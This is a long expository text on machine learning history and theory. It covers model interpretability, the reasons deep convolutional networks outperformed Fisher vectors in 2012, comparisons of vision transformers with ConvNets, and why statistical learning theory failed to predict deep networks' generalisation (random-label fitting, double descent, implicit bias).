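Linear models and decision trees deserve their reputation for transparency mainly when they are small. Suppose a linear model predicts a patient's risk of flu from 10,000 entries in medical records. Mathematicians understand its training well, but a single prediction takes 10,000 multiplications, or nearly three hours at one a second. Lipton warned that the weights can be fragile, even though they seem easier to understand because each is attached to a named input. The weight for vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Without those inputs, it might be positive because the patients most at risk were more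 likely to be vaccinated.

A decision tree makes a prediction from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is over 150. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* considers most non-linear methods black boxes but names shallow trees as an exception. Suppose that a program trains a forest of 500 trees, each on a different random sample of the records, and uses their majority vote as its prediction. A doctor can read any question in the forest and follow any one tree to its answer. But if each tree uses 20 questions to reach its answer, one prediction involves 10,000 questions, and the reason for the result may be that 310 trees voted for it, each on different grounds. Those 10,000 questions are also only a small part of the forest, because a full tree of this depth contains over a million. The training method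 is simple, but it usually chooses one question at a time and may miss the best tree.

The Fisher vector pipeline had a different weakness, because hardly any of its 131,072 numbers meant anything on its own. One might record how far a compressed mixture of brightness differences lay, on average, from the centre of prototype 203 in the top strip of the photograph. People who knew the pipeline's stages still didn't know what it had learned. When Bach and colleagues made heatmaps for such a classifier, they found that it recognised boats mostly by the water below them. A deep network relied mostly on the boats themselves. It would have been hard to guess this difference from their average precision for boats, which was 71% for the Fisher vector classifier and 77% for the deep network. Lipton noted that deep networks also have a more general advantage here, because they usually take in raw or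 lightly processed data, such as pixels, whereas linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well.

Secrecy creates another kind of black box. Suppose a company runs a model as a web service, and customers send in photographs and get back only labels. The model might be a deep network or a list of three rules, and customers have no direct way to tell. A list of rules would be a black box to the customers but not to the company's engineers, which is a good reason to define opacity relative to a person, as Humphreys did. Publishing the rules would solve the problem, but publishing a deep network would not, because the people who trained it can't explain how it chooses labels either.

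A radiologist may see at a glance that a scan is abnormal but be unable to say how they know. Lipton observed that humans have none of his three kinds of transparency. They can give reasons for a decision afterwards, but the process that produces the reasons may differ from the one that produced the decision. He cited evidence that when colleges attributed admissions decisions to virtues such as "leadership", the real basis was often racial or gender discrimination. In one respect an expert is harder to study than a network, because no researcher can read the strength of every connection in a living brain or rerun it with one connection removed.

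| Case | Can a person work through it? | Do its parts have a plain meaning? | Do researchers understand how it learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, 10,000 inputs | Not in a reasonable time | Inputs yes, but weights are easy to misread | Yes |
| Forest of 500 trees | One tree, but not the forest | Yes, question by question | Partly |
| Fisher vector pipeline | No | Hardly any | Mainly the final classifier |
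| 2012 deep network | No | Pixels and some first-layer filters | Not well |
| Model behind a web service | Customers cannot | Customers cannot tell | Depends on the model |
| Human expert | No | No | Not well |

Vision researchers had never had a plain account of why an older system called a particular photograph a boat, even though people had designed the system's methods. When they moved to deep networks, they gave up a stated reason for each stage and a final classifier with a mathematical guarantee.

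### Is there a short description to find?

There may be no short explanation of how a trained network works. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) noted that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students can learn to understand those lines. After training, the same network consists of millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording argued that people have so far needed a compact description of a thing to understand it in any meaningful way. For a trained network, the only compact description may be the recipe that produced it: the architecture, learning rule, loss function and a pointer to the data.

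Lillicrap and Kording compared tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a position in Go. People have long tried to distil the game into books, without much success, and however many rules a player learns, the remaining ones still contain a lot of useful information. Lillicrap and Kording expected recognising objects to be more like Go, because so much of what people know about objects follows from no general principle. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and they are red in a famous song. Attempts to shrink networks supported this view. Researchers could not easily get networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters, a six-hundredth of the number in the 2012 network, and the smaller networks were no easier for a person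 to understand.

Lillicrap and Kording give the training recipe too much credit. Batch normalisation takes only a few lines of code, but its inventors' explanation of why it works was probably wrong. Lipton considered the same kind of training and concluded that researchers did not understand how it works. The two views are compatible, because Lillicrap and Kording were impressed that people can write the recipe down, vary it and reuse it, while Lipton wanted a guarantee that it would work on a new problem.

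Temperature and pressure describe a gas well enough for many purposes, even though nobody can follow every molecule, so perhaps a network could be summarised in a similar way. Lillicrap and Kording argued that brains differ from gases because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. A trained network's weights are not interchangeable either. Simon and colleagues hope to describe deep learning through aggregate statistics, as physicists describe gases, but such statistics would do more to explain why training works than why a network answered "aeroplane".

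Grokking offers some evidence that training can find compact solutions by itself. A network that groks seems for a long time only to memorise its training set, then abruptly starts to generalise. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall at the same time. But the clearest examples come from small artificial tasks such as modular arithmetic (adding hours on a clock, for instance), which are more like tic-tac-toe than Go because there is a short rule to find.

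The better reply is that Lillicrap and Kording set a very high standard. They wanted a description short enough to communicate but complete enough that a programmer could write the network from it instead of training one. Most practical questions can be answered with much less. The statement "This network recognises some aeroplanes by the padding" leaves out nearly everything the network does, but researchers could test it by changing the padding, and an engineer would know from it what to fix. Simon and colleagues make a similar point about theories when they note that a map as detailed as the world would be as big as the world. Lillicrap and Kording themselves accepted that simplified descriptions of a brain could be useful, and that people might eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet.

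Researchers have since worked out partial descriptions of this kind for pieces of many networks. If the rest of a network is as irregular as Lillicrap and Kording suspected, these descriptions will be more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. A single experiment can show that a network relies on padding, but to show that it relies on nothing else of the sort, researchers would have to account for everything the description left out.

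## What gave deep networks their advantage?

The runner-up in 2012 trained on the same 1.2 million photographs as the Toronto team, so the size of the training set alone cannot explain the gap. Researchers have proposed other causes: the assumptions about images built into convolution, features learned from the labels, depth, and the computing power and training methods that made such a large network possible. The team had some evidence for each in 2012, but most of the experiments and proofs that separate their effects came later.

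### Assumptions about images

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* names two assumptions about photographs that are built into convolution. The first is locality, meaning that pixels depend mostly on nearby pixels, so a unit in an early layer needs input from only a small area. The second is that the statistics of an image are the same everywhere, so a filter that is useful in one part of the image will be useful in the others.

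The first layer shows how much these assumptions save. It takes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values and has 290,400 units.

| Connections in the first layer | Weights |
|---|---|
| Every unit takes every input | 150,528 × 290,400 ≈ 43.7 billion |
| Every unit takes an 11 by 11 area and has its own weights | 363 × 290,400 ≈ 105 million |
| Units with the same filter share its weights | 363 × 96 = 34,848 |

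(The 2012 edition gave 253,440 units, which would make the first figure about 38 billion.) Locality cuts the number of weights by a factor of about 415, and sharing cuts it by a further factor of 3,025, the number of positions each filter covers. Storing 43.7 billion weights at four bytes each would have taken 175 gigabytes, and the team's two graphics processors had three gigabytes each. The team wrote that the best possible performance of a convolutional network was "likely to be only slightly worse" than that of a fully connected one.

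Researchers knew about this advantage long before 2012. In 1989, LeCun's comparison of five small networks showed that convolution improves generalisation. Hadji and Wildes trace the design back further, to Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980, which had local connections, units much like ReLUs and a step similar to average pooling. The neocognitron learned without labels, and LeNet's main addition was backpropagation. Convolution was available for three decades without winning over vision researchers, so it can't have been enough on its own.

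### Fixed features and learned features

To see what networks gain by learning their features, researchers compare them with kernel methods, which include support vector machines. A kernel method represents each input *x* by a fixed list of features φ(*x*), and training chooses only the weights *w* in the score ⟨*w*, φ(*x*)⟩, the sum of each weight times its feature. The list can even be infinite, because the method needs only the kernel, a formula for the similarity ⟨φ(*x*), φ(*x*′)⟩ of two inputs.

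In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues found a way to make the comparison fair. In a very wide network with suitable starting weights θ₀, each weight needs to move only a tiny amount to fit the training set. The network then behaves like a linear approximation around its starting point:

*f*(*x*; θ) ≈ *f*(*x*; θ₀) + ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀) depends on the architecture and the random starting weights but not on the labels, so it acts as a fixed list of features. The kernel defined by these features is the neural tangent kernel. Researchers can use it to compare two versions of the same architecture, one that learns its features and one that doesn't.

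On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the difference was modest at first. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora et al., 2019) showed how to compute this kernel exactly for convolutional networks. The kernel scored only 6 percentage points below the corresponding network trained without batch normalisation and similar aids. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) then reached 89% accuracy with a related kernel, which corresponds to an infinitely wide network that keeps its filters random and learns only its last layer. It also used a form of pooling and added mirror images of the training photographs. This result matched the 11% error that the Toronto team had reported on CIFAR-10 with a smaller, four-layer network, even though the kernel method learned no filters.

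Jacot told Communications of the ACM that building convolutional structure into kernel methods "leads to a huge improvement in performance". Some of the credit people give learned features therefore belongs to the architecture. But the kernel matched a network from 2012, and by 2020 the best trained networks, using extra photographs, scored above 99% on CIFAR-10. The advantage of learned features also depends on the network's design. *Predicting the outputs of finite deep neural networks trained with noisy gradients* (2020) cites a study in which trained convolutional networks scored about 17 points higher than their fixed counterparts, whereas fully connected networks did better with fixed features. Computation matters too, because a standard kernel method compares every pair of training images. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images make about 1.25 billion pairs, and the contest's 1.2 million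 make about 720 billion.

In theory, learned features can have a much larger advantage. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) considers a target that is a single neuron, σ(⟨*w*\*, *x*⟩), where *w*\* is an unknown direction among *d* inputs. Gradient descent turns the network's weights towards *w*\* and needs on the order of *d* log *d* examples. A kernel that treats all directions alike has to cover every one of them, and with fewer than about *d*³ examples it can capture only the part of σ that a quadratic formula can express. If *d* is 1,000, the network needs roughly 7,000 examples, while a kernel with 100 million could still capture only the quadratic part.

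Earlier proofs of this kind assumed a particular distribution of inputs, so it was possible that fixed features lose only on specially chosen data. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, removed that assumption, settling a question that Feldman and colleagues had posed earlier that year. The task has *m* blocks of *m*² on-or-off inputs. Each block has a hidden rule that requires certain inputs to be on and others to be off, and the right answer is "yes" if any block satisfies its rule. One step of training makes some hidden units count inputs that could break a rule, and a second stage fits a linear classifier to the hidden units. The training time grows as exp(*m*^(2/3)), apart from logarithmic factors, whatever the distribution of inputs. Any fixed list of features that can express all such rules needs at least 2^(*cm*) entries, for some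 constant *c*.

Barzilai's result describes growth rates, so the advantage might appear only in enormous problems. If every unstated constant were 1 and the target error were 10%, the network's guarantee would overtake the limit on fixed features only at hundreds of millions of blocks. Mikhail Belkin, who has long championed kernel methods, objected more generally to proofs of this kind, telling Communications of the ACM that they do not show that "real neural networks in practice compute those things". Andrea Montanari of Stanford said in the same article that it is very easy to find examples where networks work well and no kernel method does. But he suspected that networks succeeded in practice through a mixture of the two, which fits the results on CIFAR-10.

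### What extra layers add

The Toronto team's evidence that depth mattered was that their network did worse when they removed a convolutional layer. This doesn't show whether a wider network with fewer layers could have done as well. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved that for some functions a shallower network can't match a deep one unless it is exponentially large.

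The proof uses a tent function *t*, which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as *x* goes from ½ to 1. Three ReLU units can compute it:

*t*(*x*) = ReLU(2 ReLU(*x*) − 4 ReLU(*x* − ½))

Passing the result through a second copy of the same three units gives two tents:

```
x          0    1/4   1/2   3/4    1
t(x)       0    1/2    1    1/2    0
t(t(x))    0     1     0     1     0
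```

As *x* goes from 0 to ½, *t*(*x*) goes from 0 to 1, so the second copy rises and falls once. Over the other half, *t*(*x*) goes back from 1 to 0, and the second copy rises and falls again. Each further copy doubles the number of peaks, so ten copies, or 30 units, make a sawtooth with 512 peaks and 1,024 straight segments. A network with one hidden layer can only add up the outputs of its units, and each ReLU contributes at most one bend, so such a network would need at least 1,023 units to produce the same sawtooth.

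The full theorem covers shallow networks that have more than one layer and only approximate the sawtooth. For every whole number *k*, Telgarsky built a network with 2*k*³ + 8 layers and 3*k*³ + 12 units. The output of any ReLU network with at most *k* layers and 2^*k* units differs from that network's output by at least 1/64 on average, for inputs between 0 and 1. With *k* = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, and a network of 20 layers would need more than a million units to bring the average difference below 1/64.

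Real networks look very different from this one, which has 16,008 layers of one or two units each. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only some explicit functions. The sawtooth is also an odd function to want to learn, since each copy of the tent doubles its steepness. In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015), Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir proved a similar exponential gap between two and three layers for much less steep functions of many inputs. But nobody has shown that recognising a dog is a function of this kind. These theorems also describe only what a network can represent, and gradient descent might never find the right weights.

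*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studied learning directly, using an artificial task called the random hierarchy model. Photographs seem to have parts within parts. A face contains eyes and a mouth, and an eye contains edges. The task has the same kind of structure. A class generates one of *m* possible groups of *s* high-level features. Each of those features generates one of *m* possible groups of *s* lower-level features, and so on through *L* levels. The *m* groups that a feature can generate are synonyms for one another. The network receives only the *s*^*L* symbols at the lowest level and has to predict the class.

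Suppose there are 8 classes, 8 synonyms for everything, groups of two and three levels. The bottom row then has 8 symbols, and there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible rows. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks needed roughly

*P*\* = (number of classes) × *m*^*L*

training examples, which comes to 8 × 8³ = 4,096 here. Networks with two layers needed a fixed share of all possible rows, and that number grows exponentially with the length of the row.

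Deep networks managed with so few because they could learn the synonyms. A pair of symbols in a given position occurs more often in some classes than in others, and synonymous pairs have the same pattern of frequencies. A network that gives synonyms the same internal representation has in effect shortened the row from 8 symbols to 4, and it can repeat the trick at the next level. But in a small training set, chance variation hides the differences in frequency. If there are *v* different symbols at each level and *P* training examples, the relative sizes are roughly

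difference between classes ≈ (*m*^*L* / *mv*)^(−1/2)

chance variation ≈ (*P* / (classes × *mv*))^(−1/2)

The two are equal when *P* is the number of classes times *m*^*L*, which is exactly *P*\*. The researchers also found that swapping synonyms in the input stopped changing the second layer's outputs once the training set reached about this size.

In this model, success depended on depth, learned features and local clues to the class, but not on convolution. Deep networks that barely changed their features during training needed exponentially many examples, even when their architecture matched the hierarchy. When Cagnetta and colleagues changed the rules so that no small group of symbols was more common in one class than another, deep convolutional networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible rows. Deep fully connected networks learned the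 original task about as well as convolutional ones.

The researchers also applied the formula to CIFAR-10, a real dataset with 10 classes. Assuming three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, the formula gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the numbers of levels and synonyms were reasonable guesses, and the range is so wide that the actual number could easily fall within it by chance.

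### Data, computing power and trainability

In 2017, Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation" than anyone had in the 1980s. They called ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues had built, the essential missing ingredient. Before ImageNet, collections of labelled images typically held tens of thousands of pictures.

The team also enlarged its training set. They shrank each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and trained on random 224 by 224 crops and their mirror images, which gave 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of each photograph. Like convolution, this data augmentation builds in the assumption that a shifted dog is still a dog, and it adds the same assumption for a mirrored one. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* shows that, for certain kernels, building in the assumption about shifts by averaging features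 over all positions is equivalent to training on every shifted copy of each image.

Most of the team's other choices made the network faster to train or allowed it to be bigger. Earlier networks often used the function tanh, which flattens out for large inputs. At an input of 3 its slope is only about 0.01, so hardly any of the correction from a wrong answer reaches earlier layers. The team instead used the ReLU, which has a slope of 1 for every positive input.

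| Choice | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| ReLU instead of tanh | A four-layer network reached 25% training error on CIFAR-10 six times faster |
| Two graphics processors, with twice as many filters in most convolutional layers | Top-5 error 1.2 points lower |
| Random crops and mirror images | No figure, but substantial overfitting without them |
| Random changes to colour and lighting | Top-1 error over 1 point lower |
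| Averaging the answers for ten crops of each test photograph | Top-5 error 1.3 points lower |
| Dropout | Less overfitting (no figure), but about twice as many training steps |

These gains are small compared with the network's lead over the best Fisher vector result, which was 8.7 points of top-5 error on the 2010 test set. The two top-5 gains in the table total 2.5 points, and pooling over overlapping areas and damping units with very active neighbours contributed another 1.5. Even if these effects simply added up, which they may not, they would explain less than half of the lead. The rest must involve things that the team did not vary one at a time, such as convolution, learned filters and the number of photographs.

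Data probably mattered, even though the runner-up had the same photographs. Labels could improve every filter in the Toronto team's network but only the final classifier in the older pipeline, so each additional photograph may have helped the Toronto team more.

### Did it have to be convolution?

In 2020 a group at Google tested how much the assumptions about images mattered by removing most of them. Their vision transformer adapts the transformer, a type of network designed for language. It cuts a photograph into patches, each 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In each layer, a step called self-attention gives every patch a weighted average of information from all the patches, near or far, with weights that depend on their contents. The network also learns a code for each patch's position, but at the start of training these codes contain no information about which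 patches are neighbours.

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) first trained the Vision Transformer on ImageNet's 1.3 million contest photographs. Without strong measures against overfitting, it scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size, which are much deeper convolutional networks from 2015. When they instead trained it on Google's private collection of 303 million labelled photographs and then adjusted it to ImageNet, their best version reached 88.55% top-1 accuracy. A large ResNet trained on the same collection reached 87.54% and took about four times as much computation. The researchers concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

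Later work supported half of that conclusion. Transformers didn't need convolution's assumptions once they had enough data, but the assumptions did not hold convolutional networks back either. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes a modernised convolutional network that performed as well as or better than a transformer of similar size. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, trained convolutional networks called NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images and compared them with published transformers that had used 3 billion:

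| Network | Type | Computation (estimated TPU-v4 core hours) | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The best NFNet had scored 86.8% without any extra images. Smith and colleagues concluded that data and computation matter most for any sensibly designed network. The datasets were not identical, but differences of a tenth or two of a point would hardly justify preferring either type.

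The most recent comparisons mostly show that convolution helps when data is scarce. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compares two versions of a program that finds objects in satellite images, one built on a convolutional network with 95 million parameters and the other on a transformer with 97 million. The convolutional version scored 11 points higher on one dataset in AP50, a measure of detection accuracy, but the gap was smaller on a larger dataset. Prior training on other images can change this. *SpiderNets* (2025) used a few hundred labelled pictures to predict how much fear an image would cause. Transformers already trained on large collections made better use of the small dataset than convolutional networks did, though a transformer and a convolutional network had the two lowest projected error rates.

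Networks with similar accuracy might still process images differently, and researchers have looked for such differences by comparing networks with the human brain. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) cites a controlled study by Conwell and colleagues (2024), who tested how well networks predicted activity in brain regions that recognise objects. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted it about equally well after matched training. The training images and task made more difference than the architecture.

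### How far is the question answered?

Convolution now looks like a way to reduce the data and computation a network needs, which mattered a great deal in 2012. The Toronto team had six gigabytes of memory and less than a week per training run, so convolution was close to a necessity for them. With the hardware of 2020, a transformer trained only on the contest photographs would almost certainly have beaten the Fisher vectors. Such a transformer came within a few percentage points of ResNets, which were far more accurate than the 2012 network.

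Learning features from labels through many layers is a better candidate for the lasting cause of the advantage, because convolutional networks and transformers both do it and the Fisher vector pipeline did not. Theory supports this, though mostly with artificial tasks. The strongest evidence against it is the kernel with random filters that reached 89% on CIFAR-10, but nobody has shown that fixed features can match the much better networks that came later.

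Nobody can say how many of the 9.8 points each cause contributed, and the question may have no definite answer. In the random hierarchy model, depth greatly helped networks that learned their features but barely helped those that didn't, so it would make no sense to give depth and feature learning separate shares. Most of all, researchers lack a precise account of which properties of photographs let networks learn from so few of them. Simon and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there was still "no unified scientific framework" to explain why deep learning works, and that most training methods still came from trial and error. The proposed causes also don't explain why the 2012 network did well on photographs it had never seen, even though it had about 50 parameters for every training photograph. This puzzled statisticians more than the size of the lead.

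## Why did statistical theory predict that such large networks would fail?

A system with 50 parameters for every training photograph can fit its training set without learning anything that applies to new photographs. Statisticians had warned of this for decades, and LeCun drew the same lesson from his small digit-recognition networks in 1989. Statistical learning theory expresses the warning mathematically, mainly through generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a system can do on new examples than on its training set.

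### The simplest bound

Suppose someone picks a network before seeing any training photographs. Its error rate on *n* randomly chosen photographs will usually be close to its error rate on all photographs of that kind, just as a poll's results are usually close to the views of the whole population. The chance that the error rate on the sample is more than ε below the overall error rate is at most *e*^(−2*n*ε²). With 1.2 million photographs and an ε of one percentage point, this bound is *e*^(−240), which is practically zero.

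Training, however, picks the network after using the photographs, from an enormous set *H* of possible networks. If enough people guess the results of ten coin tosses, somebody will get all ten right by luck, and some network in *H* may suit the training photographs by luck in the same way. The chance that this happens to at least one of the |*H*| networks is at most |*H*| times the limit for a single network. Setting |*H*| × *e*^(−2*n*ε²) equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

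test error ≤ training error + √((ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

Test error here means the error rate on all photographs from the same source as the training set. The bound holds for every network in *H* at once, so it holds for whichever one training produces.

The 2012 network had 60 million weights. At 32 bits each, they take up 1.92 billion bits, so there are at most 2^1,920,000,000 possible networks and ln |*H*| is about 1.33 billion. For 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) adds only 3. Dividing by 2*n*, or 2.4 million, gives about 554, whose square root is about 23.5. The bound is useless here because it allows the test error to exceed the training error by up to 23.5, and an error rate can't exceed 1.

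For a gap of 0.2, ln |*H*| would have to be about 96,000. Every possible network would then have to be describable in about 17 kilobytes, but the weights of the 2012 network take up 240 megabytes. Reaching the same gap with that network would have required about 17 billion photographs.

Counting settings of the weights is crude, because many settings produce almost the same classifier. Theorists often use the VC dimension instead, which is the largest number of examples that the classifiers in *H* can label in every possible way. Straight lines can divide three points in a plane in all eight ways, provided the points are not in a row, but no set of four points can be divided in all sixteen ways. For example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that a guarantee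 covering every possible source of examples exists only if this kind of capacity is finite, and that the guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller. In neural networks the capacity grows with the number of weights, so the large networks did no better by this measure than by counting settings.

Students learned a rule of thumb that matched these results. As a model gets more flexible, its test error first falls, because it can capture more real patterns, and then rises, because it starts to fit noise. The curve is U-shaped, and the modeller should choose the level of flexibility at its lowest point. Trevor Hastie and colleagues warned in a standard textbook that a model with no training error is "overfit to the training data and will typically generalize poorly".

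Researchers expected large networks to fail because they took the lack of a mathematical guarantee as a sign of probable overfitting, and long experience with smaller models seemed to justify this. The mathematics itself didn't imply failure. An error bound above 1 guarantees nothing, but a network can do well without a guarantee. The bound also has to hold for the worst possible source of examples, and photographs may be much easier to learn from.

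### Fitting random labels

Perhaps the networks were less flexible in practice than their size suggested. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by replacing every training label with a random one, so that there was nothing to learn except the list of labels itself. They trained the same networks with the same settings as before. These are their results for two versions of Google's Inception network, without dropout, weight decay or data augmentation:

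| Dataset | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

With random labels, test accuracy was necessarily about the same as guessing. But the network still correctly reproduced 95.2% of the more than a million random labels in its ImageNet training set. On CIFAR-10, random labels made training only slightly slower. The networks could fit random labels even when the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise, so the assumptions about images built into convolution did not prevent memorising.

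The random-label results rule out any explanation of generalization based only on how much a network can represent. Such an explanation bounds the gap between training and test accuracy using the set of possible networks and the number of examples, and shuffling the labels changes neither. With random labels on ImageNet, the gap was 95 points, so a valid bound must allow at least that much for the true labels too, where the actual gap was 40 points. The ability to fit the training data also failed to predict test accuracy on CIFAR-10. A fully connected network with three hidden layers fitted all the true labels and all the random ones, as the convolutional network did, but its test accuracy when trained on the true labels was only 52%.

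A network does not have to be large to memorise its training data. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2*n* + *d* weights can produce any chosen outputs for *n* different inputs of *d* numbers each. The proof orders the inputs along some direction and gives each one a unit that switches on just before that input's position. The first unit's weight sets the output for the first input, the second unit's weight then corrects the output for the second, and the remaining units do the same for the other inputs. For 1.2 million photographs of 150,528 values each, about 2.6 million weights are enough, and the 2012 network had 60 million.

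The usual remedies for overfitting helped but were not essential. Data augmentation, dropout and weight decay together raised the ImageNet network's top-1 test accuracy from 59.8% to 77.8%. Without any of them, its top-5 accuracy was still 80.4%, not far below the 2012 network's 83.6%. Even with dropout and weight decay, the network memorised 91% of the random labels.

### Counting only the networks that training finds

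Zhang and colleagues' experiment did not rule out a bound that covers only the part of *H* that gradient descent reaches when the labels are real, which may be small. Many researchers tried to describe this part by the size of the weights or by how far training moves them from their random starting values.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how theoretical bounds on test error change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits until they classified 99% of the training set correctly by a fixed margin. Test error fell in proportion to *m*^(−0.43), where *m* is the number of training examples, but the bounds grew in proportion to about *m*^0.68. Doubling the data therefore cut the test error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by about 60%. The bounds behaved better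 when training used larger batches, but a useful explanation should not depend on batch size.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some cases no bound of this kind can work, however narrow the set of networks. In their simplest example, each input has a part that reveals the class and a long list of random numbers that do not. The trained classifier gets nearly all new examples right, but the random numbers in its training set also affect its weights. Reversing the signs of all those numbers makes the classifier get every training example wrong. The altered set was just as likely to come up as the original. So for any training set, gradient descent could have trained on the altered version instead and produced a classifier that does well in general but gets the entire original set wrong. A bound that covers every classifier gradient descent might produce must include this one, so it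 has to allow a gap close to 1.

These examples are artificial, and the proof does not cover training with weight decay. But the examples show that a classifier can be simple in nearly every respect and still have small irregularities that make this method of proof fail.

### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) examined what happens to the U-shaped curve as a model keeps growing. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 images of digits and varied the number of units. Test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters (4,000 examples times 10 classes, or roughly 50 hidden units), where the network could only just fit its training set, then fell again as they added more units. They called this pattern double descent and also found it in random forests.

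A small linear model shows how this works, using a formula from Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. The right answer is a weighted sum of 100 inputs plus some noise. All the inputs vary equally and independently, the squares of the true weights add up to 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.04. A program gets 40 training examples but uses only *p* of the inputs, chosen at random. It picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the training set. If several choices fit perfectly, it takes the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The average squared error on new examples is

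(1.04 − *p*/100) × (1 + *p*/(39 − *p*)) if *p* is at most 38

(*p* − 40)/100 + (1.04 − *p*/100) × (1 + 40/(*p* − 41)) if *p* is at least 42

| Inputs used | Test error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 |
| 30 | 3.21 |
| 38 | 25.7 |
| 39 to 41 | Infinite |
| 42 | 25.4 |
| 50 | 3.04 |
| 60 | 1.57 |
| 80 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

The factor (1.04 − *p*/100) is the variation that the program can't account for, which comes from noise and the inputs it leaves out. With 40 inputs and 40 examples, only one set of weights fits the examples perfectly, and those weights are often huge because they must fit the unexplained variation too. With 100 inputs, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the smallest of them predicts new examples much more accurately. The training error doesn't show this difference because it is zero from 40 inputs onwards.

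The older advice is still right for someone who knows which inputs matter. If the squares of the true weights shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the program adds inputs in that order, the formula for the general case gives a lowest error of about 0.12, with 14 inputs, compared with 0.67 with all 100. Engineers who designed features by hand were counting on having this kind of knowledge. Hastie and colleagues showed that the right penalty on large weights removes the peak.

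It is unclear how far double descent explains the ImageNet networks. Belkin and colleagues' rule of thumb implies that a network would need about a billion parameters to fit a million photographs in a thousand categories, so they thought the old U-shaped curve was often the better guide for such datasets. That would put the 2012 network on the classical side of the peak. But Zhang and colleagues' network fitted 95% of its random labels with far fewer than a billion parameters, so the rule may put the threshold too high.

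### Does gradient descent choose well?

When many networks fit the training set perfectly, something other than the training error must determine which one training produces. Gradient descent can do this even if nobody designed it to. Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, with both inputs equal to 1 and a correct answer of 2. Weights of 1 and 1 fit, but so do 101 and −99. If both weights start at zero, their derivatives are always equal, so they rise together and stop at 1 and 1. For a new example with inputs 1 and 0, these weights give 1, whereas 101 and −99 give 101.

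Zhang and colleagues showed that in linear models with more weights than examples, gradient descent starting from zero always ends at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. This tendency, which no one programmed in, is an example of implicit bias. They also warned against relying on it too much, because on handwritten digits, one way of preparing the images halved such a model's test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%, but raised the length of its weight vector from about 220 to 390.

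Another proposal is that gradient descent with small batches ends up in flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. In small experiments, Johannsen (2026), *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found that the sharpest curvature was 11.8 times lower with small batches than with large ones, and test accuracy was 1.61 points higher. But flatness alone cannot explain the higher accuracy, because curvature depends partly on how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights and biases that feed a layer and halving the weights that leave it changes the curvature but not the network's outputs.

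The network's design, rather than the training method, might be the main reason large networks succeed on new data. If a small part of a network is enough to fit the training data, the remaining weights can take many different values as long as they don't interfere. A network that memorises the data needs nearly all its weights to do so, which leaves them little freedom to vary. Weight settings that fit the data by computing something simple could therefore greatly outnumber the other settings that fit, and almost any method of finding a fit would find a simple one. Researchers test this with "guess and check", which draws random weights until some fit the data.

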